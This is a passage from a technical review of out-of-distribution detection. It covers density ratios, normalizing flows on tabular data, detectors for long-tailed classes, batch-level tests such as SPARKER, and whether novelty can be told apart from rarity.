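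Li and colleagues point out another advantage of the ratio, which is that it doesn't depend on the units and coordinates that describe an input, as density does. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, every value has the same density, but if someone records x² instead, values near 0 have the highest density. The ratio stays the same because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor. But a ratio between two trained models is reliable only to the extent that the second model resembles the real OOD source. Comparing a fine-tuned language model with its base model has the same weakness.

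### Better generative models and tabular data

A more accurate model of the ID data can be a worse detector, as with the Gaussians fitted to a ResNet-50's features. In the example with two bell curves, a model centred on −1 fits the ID data worse than one centred on 0 but has a higher AUROC (0.919 versus 0.855). As the centre moves further left, the AUROC approaches its maximum of 0.921, because the score then depends almost entirely on how far right an input lies.

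Li and colleagues found a related pattern in models of whole images. They trained normalizing flows of several sizes on celebrity face photographs and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The flows with the worst fit were poor detectors, but AUROC eventually fell as the fit improved further. They also tested a *diffusion model*, which learns to remove noise from images, trained on ImageNet-1k. Using its training loss as the OOD score detected iNaturalist photographs reasonably well but failed completely on Textures. The model could often reconstruct a noisy texture accurately although it had never trained on that collection. The ability to restore surfaces and edges apparently carries over to images of new things, so the loss is a poor sign of novelty.

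The failure is much less common outside images. Kim and colleagues tested a simple normalizing flow on 47 tabular datasets, where each input is a row of measurements. They trained it on half of the normal rows and treated low likelihood as a sign of an anomaly. The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of 14 methods, and the runner-up's was 0.836. The flow ranked ninth or lower on only 6% of the datasets.

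They give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small image has 3,072 values, and the columns are less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. In the pixel example, reducing the dimension from 3,072 to 10 shrinks the OOD input's advantage in log density from 1,152 nats to less than 4.

The claim that failures are rare also depends on how a failure is defined. Kim and colleagues count one only if a large enough share of the other detectors do better and each of those detectors leads by more than a set margin. On a dataset about yeast, the flow's AUROC was below 0.5 and seven of the 13 other methods did better, but this did not count as a failure because one of the seven led by just 0.0002. Most of the 13 were also below 0.5, and it is sensible not to count a failure when the task is hard for every method. But the rule is also lenient,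 since one method's narrow lead can keep a result from counting as a failure even when many others lead by a lot. The average AUROC and the ranking do not depend on this rule, so they are better evidence that likelihood works on tabular data.

The same flow also did well on some datasets of features, which are vectors that a network has produced from images or text. Its AUROC was 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.584 on house numbers and 0.501 on film reviews, so using features instead of pixels does not guarantee success. Kim and colleagues also treat anomaly detection and OOD detection as the same task. An anomaly in these tests could be a rare case from the ordinary source, so a high AUROC does not show that the flow can distinguish rare inputs from new kinds of input.

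### Ambiguous pictures and rare classes

Scores that measure a classifier's uncertainty have trouble separating ambiguous inputs from new ones. Li and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels with photographs from ImageNet-OOD and found an AUROC of only about 0.6. This means that in roughly four of ten pairs, with one photograph from each set, the familiar photograph was scored as more novel. A detector using such a score can flag a photograph because its label is uncertain, even though it doesn't come from a new source. These photographs need no investigation, because any of their valid labels would be right.

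Rare classes cause a similar confusion. In a *long-tailed* dataset, a few common classes (the *head*) contain most of the examples, and many others (the *tail*) contain few. Researchers create long-tailed datasets by deleting images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1k to make CIFAR10-LT, CIFAR100-LT and ImageNet-LT. In the two CIFAR versions, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest.

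*Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes two typical errors. Detectors reject images from tail classes as OOD, and classifiers assign OOD images to head classes. The first could happen because a network that has seen five pictures of a class has learned little about what belongs to it, and the second because a head class covers so many variations that an unfamiliar object may resemble one of them. Udayangani and colleagues found that an ordinary pretrained network confused tail classes with other classes more often, and also with OOD inputs.

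*EAT*, by Wei, Wang and Zhang (2023), studied whether a detector can distinguish OOD data from tail-class samples. Its method trains on unlabelled OOD images and assigns them to several extra classes, for instance 30 alongside the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, because the images are too varied to fit easily into one class. It also cuts objects out of tail-class images and pastes them onto OOD backgrounds. The network then has to recognise the object, since the background no longer shows whether an image is ID.

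The 2025 method by Feng, Ge and colleagues, RSCL, uses a single extra class for OOD images and adds *contrastive* training, which pulls related images together in feature space and pushes others apart. A number called the temperature controls the strength of this effect. RSCL sets it separately for each class,

τ_c = τ (1 − √(e/E) √n_c),

where τ is the starting temperature, e is the number of training rounds completed out of E, and n_c is the rescaled size of the class. The temperature falls during training, and falls furthest for the largest classes. RSCL also selects OOD training images according to whether they resemble head classes, tail classes or neither.

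Udayangani and colleagues start from a pretrained network and adjust its internal averages and variances to suit the long-tailed data. They then connect each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and train a second network that combines each image's features with those of its neighbours. The neighbours' features can add information when a tail-class image's own feature vector is uninformative.

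The table gives AUROC, averaged over six OOD sets for the two CIFAR versions. EAT appears twice because the two teams report different results for it.

| Method | CIFAR10-LT | CIFAR100-LT | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAT, reported with RSCL | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| RSCL | 0.935 | 0.761 | 0.789 |
| EAT, reported with the neighbour method | 0.929 | 0.755 | 0.698 |
| Pretrained network with MSP | 0.941 | 0.790 | 0.723 |
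| Neighbour method | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.748 |

Much of RSCL's improvement comes from extra data. On CIFAR100-LT, MSP's AUROC was 0.614 for a network trained without OOD images. Adding one class of OOD images raised it to 0.739, and the rest of RSCL raised it further, to 0.761. Pretraining was just as important for the neighbour method. On CIFAR10-LT, connecting neighbours lowered AUROC from 0.898 to 0.843 for a network trained from scratch but raised it from 0.914 to 0.963 for a pretrained one.

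The larger datasets remain difficult. With a threshold that catches 95% of OOD images, RSCL wrongly flags 28% of ID images on CIFAR10-LT, 63% on CIFAR100-LT and 73% on ImageNet-LT. With a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the neighbour method misses 11%, 50% and 82% of OOD images on the same datasets. A model can also accept a tail-class image as ID and still misclassify it. On CIFAR100-LT, RSCL's classifier correctly labelled 63% of head-class images and 23% of tail-class ones.

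The neighbour method may also have an easier task in these tests than in use. It connects test images to one another, and the CIFAR test sets contain equal numbers of every class, although the training data is long-tailed. A tail-class image therefore has as many test images from its own class to connect to as a head-class image does. If the tail class were still 100 times rarer than the head class in use, most of the image's neighbours might be from other classes or OOD.

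### What a group of inputs can reveal

Several unusual inputs from the same source can help distinguish a new kind of input from a rare one when a single input is not enough. Suppose each camera sends inputs only from the distribution centred on 0 or only from the one centred on 2, and 1% of cameras are of the second, new kind. After one input at 2, there is a 7% chance that the camera is of the new kind. The likelihood ratios of independent inputs multiply, so a second input at 2 raises the chance to 36%, and a third raises it to 80%.

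Groups also help when only some of the inputs are new. If 1% of a batch comes from the OOD source, the density of the batch at x, relative to the reference, is

0.99 + 0.01 × p_ood(x)/p_id(x).

This score rises with the likelihood ratio, so it ranks inputs exactly as the ideal detector would. Rare in-distribution inputs appear about as often in the batch as in the reference, but novel inputs appear more often. In the example with two bell curves, values near 2 are about 6% more common in the batch than in the reference, while values near −3 are 1% less common.

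A developer needs a large batch to detect an excess of inputs in one region of feature space. Suppose 1% of inputs are new, and they all fall in a region that normally holds 2% of ID inputs. In a batch of 10,000, the developer would expect 200 inputs there if none were new, but would find about 298. The excess is seven standard deviations, although each input in the region has only a one in three chance of being new. In a batch of 100, the expected excess is a single input, which could easily be chance.

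A real developer doesn't know where to look, and a search through many regions will turn up some clusters by chance. SPARKER, a method from Grosso, Hindupur and colleagues (2025) in *Sparse, self-organizing ensembles of local kernels detect rare statistical anomalies*, is designed for this problem. It compares a batch D with a reference sample R that contains no anomalies, by finding the function f that minimises

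w Σ_R (e^f(x) − 1) − Σ_D f(x),

where w corrects for the different sizes of the samples. The minimum occurs where f(x) is the log of the batch's density relative to the reference. SPARKER builds f from a handful of Gaussian bumps, by default five. They start wide, so that they can explore the whole space, then narrow during training and settle where the two samples differ. They also compete, which discourages them from all settling in the same place.

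To test whether a difference could be due to chance, SPARKER repeats the whole search on resampled batches without anomalies. It raises an alarm only if the real batch differs from the reference more than nearly all the resampled batches do. This accounts for chance clusters because the search can also find them in the resampled batches.

Grosso and colleagues tested SPARKER on the "striped" class from Textures, which logit scores could not separate from ImageNet photographs. When striped images made up 1% of the batch and the false-alarm rate was 5%, SPARKER detected the anomaly in 46% of trials. Methods that look for inputs far from the reference data detected it in less than 20%. The 46% comes from 100 trials, so it is uncertain by about five percentage points either way.

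After an alarm, someone can inspect the inputs where f is highest. In one analysis, a cut-off on f selected 92.5% of the striped images and 1.1% of the others. Many of the wrongly selected ImageNet photographs also showed stripes. The network associated the new images with known classes such as "zebra", "tiger" and "dishrag". The excess was in a region that rare in-distribution images and novel ones shared, so a person still had to sort them.

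In an experiment with text, Grosso and colleagues had a version of Llama 3 write lines in the style of Dante's *Divine Comedy* and mixed them with genuine ones in samples of 1,000 lines. When 5% of the lines were artificial, SPARKER detected their presence almost every time, through two repeated openings. One, "Poca sapienza è" ("little wisdom is"), never appears in the poem, so it was new. The other, "E come quei che" ("and like those who"), does appear in the poem and stood out only because it was too frequent.

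An excess of rare inputs can mean that something familiar has become more common. If one photograph in 10,000 normally shows a hairless cat, a batch of 10,000 will contain five or more only about 0.4% of the time. Five hairless cats therefore suggest that the source of the photographs has changed, perhaps because a breeder has started using the service. They are still cats, though, so none of them would count as OOD under the stricter definition from Zhang and colleagues.

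The inputs also have to be independent. A hundred frames from one video of one hairless cat look like a large excess but amount to little more than one observation. A group test can also miss real novelty if the new inputs differ from one another, because they form no cluster. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as one such case.

### The extra information each approach needs

A sample of in-distribution data can show on its own that an input is unusual, but telling whether the input is rare or new requires additional information, which each approach gets from a different source.

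| Approach | Extra information | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | None beyond the ID sample | Flags rare ID inputs and can miss simple OOD ones |
| Typicality test | A property of the input to measure | Misses OOD inputs for which that property is normal |
| Ratio of two density models | A second model that resembles the OOD source | Fails on OOD inputs unlike the second model |
| Long-tailed training | Class labels and OOD training images | May not transfer to other OOD inputs |
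| Group test | A batch of inputs and a clean reference sample | Misses isolated or scattered novel inputs |

A person's judgment can also supply the missing information. The monitor that flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations mostly stopped doing so after its developers added 20 of them to the reference data. A group test could identify a cluster to examine, but a person has to read the conversations to decide whether they belong in the reference set.

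### Whether the distinction exists without a reference

Suppose 1% of the pictures sent to a pet classifier show airplanes. The airplanes are novel if the reference is a collection of pet photographs, but they are a rare kind of ID input if the reference is everything users send. The pictures and their frequencies are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the inputs alone which description is right.

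Rarity also depends on how finely someone divides the inputs. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If half the photographs show dogs and every breed within a species is equally common, each dog breed accounts for 0.05% of the data and each cat breed for 5%. A model of breed frequencies would therefore rate every dog as 100 times rarer than any cat, while a model that counts only species would rate them as equally common. The coarser division is better for a detector meant to find other animals, but the developer has to choose it.

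Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The training data covered many genres, including fiction and conversation, and the OOD set applied the same task to image captions. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of ID examples, the uncertainty scores missed at least 95% of the captions, which is no better than chance. The scores failed completely if only the training genres count as in-distribution. But if any example of the task counts, the captions are one more genre that the model might handle well, and flagging them would be a mistake.

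Stating the reference clearly does not solve the small-sample problem that Young described. A developer who finds no hairless cats among 3,000 training photographs cannot tell whether they are rare or absent in the distribution the photographs came from. The sample only makes it unlikely that they exceed about 0.1% of that distribution.

*Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) defines novelty relative to a set of things already known. A sequence of observations is novel if it rules out every known explanation. Each known source has two typical sets, one inside the other. A sequence inside the smaller set supports that source, and one outside the larger set counts against it. If the sequence falls between the two, the answer is undetermined and the observer needs more data. This third answer suits a detector that has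 seen one strange input, since the system can wait for similar inputs before anyone decides whether to extend the training set or look for a new source.

More data does not always show whether an input is new or just rare. Prijatelj and colleagues call two explanations *observationally equivalent* if the available observations cannot confirm or rule out either one. If a new scanner produces exactly the same images as a rare setting on the old one, in the same proportions, no detector that uses only the images can tell the two apart. The scanner's serial number, stored with each image, would distinguish them.
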